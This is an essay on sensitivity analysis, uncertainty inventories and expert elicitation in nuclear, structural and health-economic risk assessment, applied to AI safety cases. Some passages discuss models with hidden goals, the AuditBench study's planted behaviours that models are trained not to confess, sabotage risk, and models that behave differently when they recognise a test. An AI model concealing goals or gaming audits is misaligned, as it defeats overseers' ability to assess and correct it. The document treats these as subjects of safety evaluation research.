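# Sensitivity analysis in nuclear, engineering and health-economic risk assessment as a precedent for AI safety cases

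## Risk estimates, uncertainty and safety cases: the background

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much the result of a calculation changes when its inputs change. Nuclear engineers, structural engineers and health economists have relied on it for decades because they have to estimate things they cannot simply count, such as the probability of a kind of accident that a given reactor has never had, the probability that a standing bridge will collapse, or the benefit of a drug to patients who will outlive the trial. Some of the inputs come from long records, and the rest come from the judgement of analysts and expert panels.

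AI developers have recently run into the same difficulty. They publish assessments of misalignment risk, meaning the expected harm from an AI system acting against what its developers and users intend, and hardly any of the inputs have a long record behind them. If the inputs are judgements, what must a risk report disclose about them before a decision-maker can rely on the result? Analysts in the older fields have had to answer that question for regulators, so their practice is an obvious place to look.

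### What each field estimates

The standard quantity in nuclear safety is core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. Core damage means that the fuel has deteriorated so far that its radioactive contents could seriously affect public health if they got out. The figures are tiny and easy to misread. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of a plant that loses its outside electricity supply 0.05 times a year. The average gap between losses is 20 years, but two could come in the same month. For an event with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the average gap is only theoretical. Analysts use such a frequency to calculate the chance that the event happens in a given period, or that several events happen together.

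One could estimate CDF by counting accidents. Siu and colleagues collected estimates that researchers made this way after the 2011 Fukushima accidents. These estimates range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, while models of individual US plants give lower figures, from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000. The guide favours models because counting treats all reactors as alike and ignores improvements made since the accidents. Counting also leaves wide uncertainty. US light-water reactors had one core-damaging accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years, which gives a point estimate of 3 in 10,000 and a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. The guide does accept that a large gap between the two methods should prompt modellers to re-examine their usual practices.

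Structural engineers estimate a probability of failure, which is the chance that the load on a structure exceeds its strength at some point in its service life. Loads and strengths both vary, so failure tends to happen when an unusually heavy load falls on an unusually weak member. Engineers have the least data about these cases.

Health services use health technology appraisal to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. The usual measure is cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), where one QALY is one year of life in full health. A drug that costs £12,000 more per patient than the current treatment and adds half a QALY costs an extra £24,000 per QALY gained. The trial may have covered only the first part of that gain, and the rest depends on how long the analyst assumes the benefit lasts. If the true gain is a quarter of a QALY, the cost per QALY doubles to £48,000.

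### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear analysts calculate core damage frequency (CDF) through probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates accident frequency from chains of events and failures. An event tree starts from a disturbance, called the initiating event, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from one failure and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

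In the example below, the 0.05 is the guide's figure for loss of outside power. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

```
EVENT TREE
Outside power lost (0.05 per year)
 |-- emergency power works ................... safe
 |-- emergency power fails (0.001)
      |-- power restored in time ............. safe
      |-- power not restored in time (0.1) ... CORE DAMAGE

FAULT TREE
Emergency power fails (0.001)
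 OR
 |-- one shared fault stops both generators (0.0001)
 |-- AND
      |-- generator A fails (0.03)
      |-- generator B fails (0.03)
```

The 0.001 comes from the fault tree. Two generators that fail independently fail together with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, adds 0.0001. The frequency of the whole sequence is then 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year, or five core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years. The analyst repeats this calculation for every sequence that ends in core damage. The sum of the results is the plant's total CDF, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* web page.

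That shared fault accounts for more of the risk as generators are added. If the owner installs two more, any one of which can carry the load, the chance that all four fail independently drops below one in a million. The probability of a fault that stops all of them at once is still 0.0001, which is now nearly the whole probability that all four fail. Engineers can learn a good deal about single generators from test records, but much less about faults that disable every generator together. They may therefore rely more on judgement when estimating the risk for a better-protected plant than for a worse-protected one.

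### Two kinds of uncertainty, and two analyses

Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the events themselves. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Siu and colleagues illustrate both with the example of a pump. Uncertainty about the number of times it will fail in the next series of starts is aleatory. Uncertainty about its underlying failure rate is epistemic, because the rate has some value that the analyst does not know exactly, even after the trials. They add that where to draw the line between the two is a modelling decision, so an analyst has to state which quantities the model treats as random.

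Most of the uncertainty about misalignment is epistemic. A trained model either has a hidden goal or doesn't, even if nobody knows which. Whether it encounters an opportunity to act on that goal in a given week is more a matter of chance. Running a thousand copies of one model does not average out the uncertainty about its goals, because all the copies share them.

In another NRC guide, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) sort epistemic uncertainty into parameter uncertainty (about an input's value), model uncertainty (about which model is right) and completeness uncertainty (about what the analyst has left out). For parameter uncertainty, analysts following the guide give each input a probability distribution and carry the distributions through to the result. For model uncertainty, they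 usually change the assumption in question and see how the result changes.

Those two procedures correspond to a distinction made throughout this work between uncertainty analysis, which estimates how wide the range of results is, and sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs that make it wide.

Suppose that in the power-loss sequence, the annual frequency of losing outside power could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.08, the chance that emergency power fails from 0.0005 to 0.002, and the chance that nobody restores power in time from 0.02 to 0.5. The frequency of the sequence is then 0.3 per million reactor-years with every input at its low end and 80 per million with every input at its high end. This crude uncertainty analysis doesn't show which input affects the result most. Varying one input at a time, with the others at their original values, does show this. The chance that nobody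 restores power in time moves the result from 1 to 25 per million, while neither of the other inputs can push it above 10. An engineer with money for one more study would therefore spend it on power restoration.

Nuclear practice often falls short of this. Siu and colleagues observe that when plant owners request changes to their licences, the CDF estimates they submit typically include no quantitative statement of uncertainty.

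### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and other industries adopted it later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof lies with the developer. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can serve as evidence in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an AI system with an objective that is also stated as a probability: the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or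 more must stay below one in ten million.

AI developers need something like a safety case partly because lawmakers ask for risk assessments without prescribing a method. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Car and aircraft makers have standards that set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, find no equivalent for frontier AI, so each company has to decide for itself how much assurance is enough. A written argument at least lets others check that decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes beyond release decisions by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It treats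 full safety cases as a goal the company has yet to reach.

The argument a developer can make in a safety case depends on what the system can do. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Once a model is capable of serious harm, the developer has to argue either that safeguards would contain it or that it would not use its abilities to cause harm. The second claim is about alignment, and much of the evidence for it comes from people who looked for misalignment and did not find it.

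Feakins and colleagues think this is a poor foundation. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, of which testing is only one part. An AI developer who declares a model safe because tests on the finished product found no problems has skipped most of what a safety case is for. This is a strong criticism, but a developer who documented every design decision would still have to say how likely it is that the tests missed something.

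A safety case needs a statement of confidence as well as a claim. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. "Sunny all day" is the claim, and the forecaster's record of being right 19 times in 20 is the reason to give it 95% confidence. They also worked through a fragment of a cyber-misuse safety case that had seven parts, all of which had to hold. Assuming the parts were independent, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment. They doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in parts that concern uncertain future events.

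### What a clean audit leaves behind

A clean audit is an examination of an AI model that found no sign of the misalignment it looked for. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change anyone's mind. Write M for "the model is misaligned" and C for "the audit came back clean". In odds form the rule is:

P(M | C) / P(not M | C) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(C | M) / P(C | not M)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the probability of misalignment divided by the probability of its absence after a clean audit. The first bracket is the prior odds, the same ratio before the audit. The second is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, which is the audit's miss rate (the chance that a misaligned model passes) divided by the chance that a model without the misalignment passes.

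A clean audit multiplies the prior odds that a model is misaligned by the miss rate divided by the probability that an aligned model passes. That probability cannot exceed one, so an audit that misses half of all misaligned models can at most halve the odds. The posterior odds are proportional to the prior odds, so if two people agree on the audit's error rates but their prior odds differ by a factor of ten, their posterior odds will too.

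The miss rate is hard to estimate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models do not confess to when asked. An automated investigator's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Behaviours planted through synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those planted through demonstrations, and better training against confession made detection harder. A miss rate measured on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence about the miss rate for misalignment that arises some other way.

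Small audits can miss large effects. *CleanScore* (2026), which concerns audits of benchmarks rather than of alignment, measured how often its procedure detected an advantage that the researchers had planted. With 100 test items, it never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and it detected a twenty-point advantage only 4% of the time. A null result from an audit of that size is therefore almost no evidence that there is no advantage. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically for audits that add the failures they find to those already known. An analyst who knows the detection rate can correct for the failures the audit missed, but without that rate the audit gives only an upper limit on how aligned the system is. If detection gets worse as models grow, measured alignment can stay constant while true alignment falls towards zero.

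The likelihood ratio can depend on how the analyst specifies the rival hypothesis, even when the evidence is fixed. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), a paper on weighing evidence in case studies, gives an example in which nine of twelve observations favour a hypothesis. The Bayes factor is 20.67 if the analyst treats all possible values of the rival hypothesis as equally likely, but 2.73 if a critic picks the value that best fits the observations.

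Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is laid out much like Bayes' rule. Its argument about sabotage starts with a claim headed "Prior expectations", which covers experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and then turns to the alignment assessment. But the company has published its conclusions in words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to a review of a later system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the rating has since moved to "low". The two phrases alone don't show whether the change was in the prior, the estimated miss rate, or the harm a misaligned model could do.

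## Listing what is uncertain: inputs, models and omissions

A sensitivity analysis can test only what the analyst has listed, so it starts with an inventory. NUREG-1855, by Drouin and colleagues, is the NRC's guide to compiling one. It is mainly for licensees, the companies licensed to run a plant, when they ask the NRC to approve a change. A typical request is to let a diesel generator stay out of service for longer while the reactor is running. The licensee calculates how the change affects core damage frequency (CDF) and compares the result with the regulator's published figure, called an acceptance guideline. The inventory should list everything that could change the result of this comparison.

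### Inputs, models and omissions

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about an input's value. Even an input as simple as a pump's failure rate is uncertain, because failures are rare and the limited data need interpretation. A maintenance record may show that a pump was faulty without making clear whether it would have failed to do its job in an accident. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) gives the harder example of very large earthquakes, which are too rare to support a solid statistical estimate of their frequency.

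Model uncertainty arises when there are several ways to represent something and none is clearly more correct than the others. The guide's recurring example is the seals on the pumps that circulate coolant through a pressurised-water reactor. The seals may leak if they lose cooling, and engineers have to infer how badly from data collected under different conditions. The choice of seal model can change the size of the leak, its probability and even the branches of the event tree. More data do not always settle such a choice. The NRC's course describes two computer codes, MELCOR and MAAP, that predict how a reactor core melts. Both agree well with the available data, but they make different assumptions about, for example, how far solid debris can block a flow path, and they can predict different temperatures and amounts of hydrogen.

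Some of the omissions behind completeness uncertainty are deliberate. A plant's risk model may not cover earthquakes, or accidents during shutdown. Analysts typically leave out the effects of ageing and of how the plant's organisation works, because they have not agreed on how to include them. Other things are missing because nobody has thought of them.

Drouin and colleagues concede that the distinction between parameter and model uncertainty is not sharp, since changing a parameter can amount to a small change in the model. The labels are useful mainly because analysts treat each type differently. For a known omission, they estimate how much it could matter.

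### The licensee's stages, A to F

In stage A the licensee checks that the procedure applies. The procedure is for decisions that depend on comparing the results of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) with an acceptance guideline. It does not cover decisions made while an event is unfolding, because there is no time for the analysis.

In stage B the licensee works out what the PRA has to include. For the diesel generator, that may be only the accident sequences that begin with a loss of outside power. But if the increase in risk is large enough, the licensee also needs the plant's total CDF, so the uncertainties in the whole PRA become relevant. The guide's checklist for this stage has more than forty hazards, including earthquakes, floods, space weather and mussels that clog a cooling-water intake.

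Stage C deals with anything stage B showed to be missing. In stage D the licensee puts distributions on the inputs and carries them through to the result, allowing for estimates that share the same data and so err together. The licensee then compares the mean result with the guideline. In stage E the licensee looks for modelling assumptions that could change the outcome of that comparison.

In stage F, the licensee decides what to do about the uncertainties that threaten the application. It can change the request, refine the PRA, or offer extra precautions or monitoring. It then writes up the case for the NRC's staff to review in stage G. A licensee usually has to repeat some stages. If it narrows its request in stage F, for example, it has to go back to stage B and reassess everything for the new request.

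### What to do about a known omission

The easiest way to deal with a missing item is to screen it out by showing that it cannot affect the decision. Sometimes this takes no calculation; for example, a plant in the middle of a desert does not need an avalanche model. Otherwise the analyst compares a number, such as an event's frequency, with a cut-off. Drouin and colleagues, for instance, allow an analyst to drop an initiating event that happens less than once in 100 million years.

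Each accident sequence that the analyst drops should contribute less than 1% of the CDF for its hazard. Because small omissions can add up, all the dropped sequences together should contribute less than 5%. Without the limit on the total, an analyst could split one important sequence into many small ones and discard them all. An analyst can also miss important risks by screening only the most extreme version of a hazard. For example, a hundred-year flood may need analysis even if the largest possible flood is rare enough to ignore.

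If an item survives screening by frequency or common sense, the analyst can try to bound it. A bounding analysis combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. For fire, the analyst could assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nothing puts it out. If the resulting risk is still negligible, a realistic fire model would not change the decision. The bound has to cover the full range of possibilities, so an analysis of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide does not bound the risk if a smaller or larger break could be worse. A conservative analysis uses pessimistic values, but not the most extreme ones. For example, it might raise the probability of an operator's error, whereas a bounding analysis would set it to 1.

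If the item still looks significant and the NRC has endorsed a technical standard for modelling it, the licensee must either build a model that meets the standard or narrow the application, limiting the change to the plant so that it does not affect the missing item. For example, a licensee without a fire model could leave all the equipment that protects against fire unchanged. It would still not know its fire risk, but it could argue that the change does not affect that risk.

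If there is no standard, the licensee may submit the rough estimate itself. This is practical, but it means the NRC will consider a cruder analysis for hazards that are likely to be among the less studied ones.

### How a cautious bound can mislead

Overstating a risk in a safety analysis is harmless if the only question is whether the total stays below a limit, but it causes trouble when someone uses the same analysis to find out where the risk comes from.

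Suppose a realistic analysis estimates a plant's core damage frequency from internal faults at 10 per million reactor-years, half of it from sequences in which one valve sticks. The licensee has no fire model, so it adds an upper bound of 40 per million for fire, in which the valve plays no part. The valve then accounts for 5 out of 50, or 10% of the total. If the true figure for fire is 2 per million, the valve's share is 5 out of 12, or more than 40%. An engineer who ranks equipment by its share of the total would rank the valve much too low and might spend the maintenance budget on fire doors instead.

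These numbers are invented, but Drouin and colleagues describe the same problem in real fire analyses. To avoid tracing every cable in a plant, analysts do not always give credit for all the systems that could help after a fire. The guide therefore recommends that licensees report the result for each hazard as well as the total. It treats a conservative estimate as useful mainly for showing that a risk is small, and that demonstration has to be more convincing the closer the total gets to the acceptance guideline.

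### When an assumption becomes key

A PRA contains too many assumptions for anyone to examine them all closely. Drouin and colleagues first drop the assumptions that are irrelevant to the application. They call a remaining assumption key if a credible alternative could push the result up to or over the acceptance guideline, and so change the decision. An assumption that is key for one application can be irrelevant to another.

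They give a quick test for an assumption that affects a single event in the model, such as the failure of one component. The analyst sets the probability of the event to 1 and recalculates the CDF. In their example, the plant's CDF is 3 in 100,000 per year and the limit for the application is 5 in 100,000, so the CDF could rise by a factor of about 1.7. If setting the probability to 1 raises the CDF by less than that factor, no assumption about the event can change the decision on its own.

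A larger factor shows only that the assumption might be key. Suppose that the component's failure probability in the model is 0.01, and that certain failure would triple the CDF to 9 in 100,000. CDF rises linearly with the probability of a single event, so it would reach the limit of 5 in 100,000 at a failure probability of 0.34. The assumption is key if any credible account of the component gives a failure probability that high.

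Testing assumptions one at a time can miss the effect of combining them. Many diesel generators need battery power to start, so after a loss of outside power the operators have to repair a failed generator before the batteries run down. Optimistic assumptions about battery life and repair time may each pass the test alone but fail it together. The guide tells analysts to group such assumptions and change them together.

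Whether an assumption counts as key depends largely on which alternatives count as credible. Drouin and colleagues define a credible assumption as one that comes from relevant experts and has a sound technical basis. They also object to the common practice of multiplying an input by 2, 5 or 10 without justifying the factor. But an analyst who can't think of a credible alternative, or who dismisses one too easily, will not identify the assumption as key.

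Analysts also do not have to search for alternatives if they use a "consensus model", the guide's term for a model that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. For a regulatory decision, the NRC must also have used or accepted the model for that kind of application. Some models of the pump seals now have this status. Licensees who use them do not each have to argue the choice of model again, but this does not improve understanding of how the seals behave. Under the guide, analysts must still give a distribution for the consensus model's own inputs.

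### Structural uncertainty in health models

Health appraisers classify uncertainty slightly differently. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service must fund. In its appraisal manual, NICE (2022) separates uncertainty about a model's structure from uncertainty about its inputs. It divides input uncertainty into doubt about which data source to use and doubt about how precise that source's estimate is. Structural uncertainty is close to what nuclear analysts call model uncertainty, and includes doubt about how to classify states of health and project survival beyond the end of a trial.

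In a hypothetical three-year trial, patients on the old treatment die at a rate of 25 per 100 patient-years and patients on a new drug at a rate of 20. The drug costs an extra £20,000 per patient, paid once. For simplicity, this example counts each year of life as one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and ignores discounting. The drug gains about 0.15 QALYs per patient during the trial. The rest of the gain depends on what happens after the trial, and nobody has observed that.

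| Assumption about the years after the trial | QALYs gained per patient | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| The drug keeps lowering the death rate | 1.00 | £20,000 |
| The death rate returns to that of the old treatment | 0.45 | £44,000 |
| Average of the two, weighted equally | 0.73 | £28,000 |

A larger trial of the same length would give more precise death rates for the first three years, but it would not show which assumption holds in the fourth. The choice matters because one assumption puts the drug's cost per QALY below £25,000 to £35,000, the range NICE's manual uses for the highest acceptable cost, and the other puts it above.

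NICE's usual method for such cases is scenario analysis, in which the analyst repeats the calculation under each of a representative set of plausible assumptions. Implausible scenarios are useful only for showing that even they hardly change the result. The manual also allows model averaging, in which the analyst gives each assumption a probability and uses these probabilities as weights to combine the results, as in the last row of the table. The analyst has to document the weights and any expert advice behind them. Drouin and colleagues also mention weighting, but say it is not typical in nuclear PRAs outside a few large studies and the analysis of earthquake hazards.

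Averaging gives the committee a single figure, but that figure depends on the weights. If the first assumption gets a weight of one quarter instead of one half, the cost rises to £34,000 per QALY. A committee that sees only the average also can't tell that the two assumptions lead to opposite decisions. If it sees the scenarios separately, it at least knows which assumptions it has to judge.

### Buried assumptions and unknown omissions

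Some assumptions are missing from the inventory because they look like part of the method. For example, analysts usually assume that a safety system fails at the moment the plant needs it, although it might run for hours first. This assumption affects the estimate of how long operators have to respond. Drouin and colleagues say that the resulting uncertainty is essentially unquantifiable without a more detailed model. Analysts also generally assume that such simplifications overstate the risk, and the inventory should include that assumption too.

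Other assumptions are reasonable at first but later stop being true. An analyst may leave tornadoes out of a PRA because barriers protect the plant from flying debris. If workers temporarily move a barrier, the omission is no longer justified, but the model stays the same. The guide's remedy is for the analyst to go through the industry's PRA standard requirement by requirement, ask at each one whether the modellers had to assume something, and record the answer. The licensee then has to describe the significant assumptions in its submission, where a reviewer can challenge them.

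No such search is certain to find everything. The NRC's course illustrates completeness uncertainty with the Davis-Besse plant, where long exposure to concentrated boric acid severely damaged the head of the reactor vessel. According to the NRC, engineers have sometimes greatly underestimated corrosion from known leaks because they were wrong about the nature of the leak or the conditions around it. An apparent unknown can therefore be a known process about which engineers made a wrong assumption, and a more careful inventory might have caught the mistake.

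Drouin and colleagues state clearly that analysis cannot help with failures that nobody has imagined. A bound requires a worst credible outcome, and nobody can specify one for a failure mode that is not on the list. They leave these omissions to measures outside the PRA: defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that no single failure is enough), safety margins (equipment that can withstand more than it is expected to face) and monitoring after the change. None of these measures produces a number to add to the CDF, so a CDF far below the guideline is not evidence that the unknown omissions are small. The same is true of an AI risk estimate that leaves out a route to harm. Monitoring also has limits, because it needs something measurable and enough data to reveal a trend. It can detect a slow decline in a pump's reliability, but it is little use against a failure whose first visible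 sign is the accident.

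## Getting ranges and distributions from data and experts

Each input on the analyst's list needs a low, a central and a high value, or a full probability distribution. If there are good records, the analyst can calculate these. Otherwise someone has to estimate them using judgement, and how the analyst asks can greatly change the answer.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose an emergency generator has started 300 times without a failure. Its failure probability is not zero, but it can't be very high either. To find an upper bound, the analyst asks how high the probability could be before the clean record became surprising. If each start fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n starts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

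(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 300 starts with no failures, the bound is about 1%. One failure in n starts would raise it to about 4.7/n, and two failures to about 6.3/n.

The central value is harder to estimate. Analysts often get it from Bayes' rule, starting from a prior that is meant to contain little information. One such prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1 in 600 for the generator, while another, which treats all probabilities as equally likely, gives about 1 in 300. The choice changes the estimate by a factor of two because there are no failures on record. With hundreds of failures, it would hardly matter.

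The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials resemble future use and that someone notices every failure. If inspectors notice only half the failures, the bound doubles. An AI developer that runs 3,000 test tasks without seeing sabotage can claim, at best, a rate below 1 in 1,000 tasks. At that rate, a model could still commit sabotage a thousand times in a million tasks. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take three million tests with no sabotage seen, and even those would be weak evidence about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

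### How an elicitation works

Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for turning experts' judgements into probabilities. Much of the nuclear guidance on it comes from *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the report of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a group of seven specialists. The committee adapted a seven-step process that grew out of NUREG-1150, an NRC study of severe accidents that used inputs elicited from experts.

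The organisers first decide which questions are important enough to justify the expense, and then choose the experts. For a study of earthquakes at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, candidates had to be willing to stop promoting their own theories and judge all the theories on the data. The organisers could remove an expert who refused. Someone strongly committed to one theory could still address the panel as an advocate.

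Next, the experts discuss the questions and often reword them, because apparent disagreements frequently come from people answering different questions. Trainers then teach them to express uncertainty as a probability, since a geologist may know a fault well but have little practice doing this. The trainers also warn them about overconfidence, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

In the interview, the expert gives quantiles, often the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which supply the low, central and high values for a sensitivity analysis. The 5th percentile, for example, is the value that the expert thinks the true figure has a 5% chance of falling below. The expert also records the reasons for each answer. The organisers then show the panel everyone's answers and how those answers affect the final result, let the experts revise them, and combine them.

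### How often experts' ranges are wrong

Training is designed to correct overconfidence because it is common and large. In an experiment Alpert and Raiffa published in 1982, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 of every 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

Specialists working in their own field can do just as badly. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven prominent geotechnical engineers to predict how high a test embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers were well calibrated and judged independently, all seven would miss less than 1% of the time, although engineers who rely on the same theory are not independent.

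Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that measures this problem and uses the results to weight the experts. Each expert answers the questions of interest, along with test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true value in ten should fall outside the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. An expert who misses four out of ten is probably not well calibrated, because a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1% of the time.

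Cooke's calibration score is a probability of this kind, calculated from how the true values fall among all the expert's quantiles. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. A well-calibrated expert who gives very wide ranges may therefore get little weight. An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets none, which can happen when the ranges are narrow and miss the true values.

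Colson and Cooke collected the results of 33 professional studies that used the method. In a 2018 review they reported that 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. In 2017 they tested performance weights by calculating them from some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. However, the gain came from narrower distributions, and equal weights did better on calibration alone.

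The method also needs suitable test questions. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may be no better than others at judging whether a model has a hidden goal, and very few questions about hidden goals have known answers to test people against.

### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Seismic hazard is the yearly probability that shaking at a site exceeds a given strength. In the 1980s, two organizations estimated it for nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, where large earthquakes are rare. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered 56 of them for the power companies. Livermore asked 11 experts how often earthquakes of different sizes occur and 5 others how strongly the ground would shake. EPRI divided its earth scientists into six teams, and its analysts chose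 and weighted three models of ground shaking.

The two studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer. The National Research Council, which reviewed SSHAC's work, points out that when estimates span several orders of magnitude, the largest ones dominate the average.

Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of severe shaking at 1 in a million and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in a million and the mean is about 200 in a million, nearly all of it from the fifth expert. An analyst who averages the logarithms instead gets about 4 in a million. The high mean is justified if the fifth expert has a one-in-five chance of being right, but equal weighting assigns that chance whatever the expert's reasons.

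Livermore had such an expert, ground-motion expert number 5. The dispute over this expert came up during the drafting of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), which explained how to use the two studies at the department's sites. An earlier draft left out the expert's results. When a later draft included them, a reviewer told the department that including them raised the estimated ground acceleration by 25% to 40% and that they were outliers.

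Another cause was the wording of Livermore's questions. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with the equation log N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m. Livermore asked experts for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each. Suppose an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 1, which imply an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years and one of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000 years. The expert adds that a could be as high as 3.5 and b as low as 0.8. Each value sounds reasonable, but together they imply an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more about every 130 years. They also imply two earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more every year, which local records would easily rule out.

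In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, by interview instead of questionnaire. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* reports that the interviewers asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two magnitudes and gave the experts curves based on past earthquakes. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges became much narrower. This alone cut the mean hazard by a factor of about five for shaking of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. With new ground-motion estimates, the reduction was a factor of 5 to 30.

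The mean can fall this much without a change in the central estimate because the distributions are lopsided. In a lognormal distribution, a common choice for small probabilities, the mean is about 12 times the median if the 85th percentile is 10 times the median, but only about 2.4 times the median if the 85th percentile is 4 times the median. The range an expert gives can therefore affect a mean risk estimate as much as the best guess. Even in Livermore's revised results for the Arkansas plant, the mean probability of shaking above roughly a quarter of g is more than four times the median.

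According to the National Research Council, the two studies differed by a small factor after the correction, but Budnitz and colleagues say that no completely satisfactory explanation of the differences emerged. Estimates also continued to change after the two studies came into closer agreement. For the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the revised Livermore study gave an acceleration of about 0.28g at a mean frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 194* describes a later study that gave about 0.45g, mainly because it added a seismic zone in eastern Tennessee.

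### The committee's answer

SSHAC concluded that the hardest problems in such studies were procedural. In the earlier studies, experts had not met enough, and it was often unclear who was responsible for the combined result. For the most contentious questions, the committee therefore proposed a small team that runs the discussions, combines the judgements and takes responsibility for the result.

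The experts on the panel answer in two rounds. In the first, they evaluate the evidence and give their own estimates and uncertainties. In the second, they estimate what the whole community of informed specialists would conclude if it had the same information and discussions. For example, an expert may give a low estimate in the first round and say in the second that most colleagues would give a higher one.

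Budnitz and colleagues seek agreement on a distribution that represents the community's range of views. They think that experts can rarely agree on a single value or model when there is real uncertainty, and that pressure to agree can hide that uncertainty. In their workshops, experts who disagreed about which single ground-motion model to use gave very similar weights when asked to spread them over all the models.

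The committee expected good discussion to make equal weights appropriate in most cases, but it did not want organisers to commit to them in advance. If an expert still holds an outlying view without good support, the team can give that view less weight. This prevents one expert from dominating the mean, but it also gives the team considerable power over the result. The main safeguards are written reasons and peer reviewers who follow the study from the start.

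The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still uses the SSHAC process. Its 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describes four levels of effort. After Fukushima, US plants reassessed their earthquake hazards at the second-highest level. The stated aim is now to represent the "technically defensible interpretations" of the evidence. This is better than representing the community's opinion if the community is wrong, though specialists still have to decide which interpretations are defensible.

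There is less evidence that the process produces accurate answers. The National Research Council's panel complained that SSHAC claimed to have reviewed many earlier studies but cited only the Livermore and EPRI ones. Unlike Cooke's method, the seven steps don't include scoring experts on questions with known answers. Nobody can check the final estimates for very rare earthquakes within a useful time.

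### Elicitation for health decisions

Health appraisers usually have less time and money for elicitation than nuclear regulators. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) wrote *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* for them. It favours asking experts separately and combining their distributions mathematically, so that a confident speaker cannot sway the group. It also recommends asking experts about quantities they could in principle observe. A cancer specialist can more easily say how many of 100 patients will be alive after five years than estimate a parameter of a survival curve.

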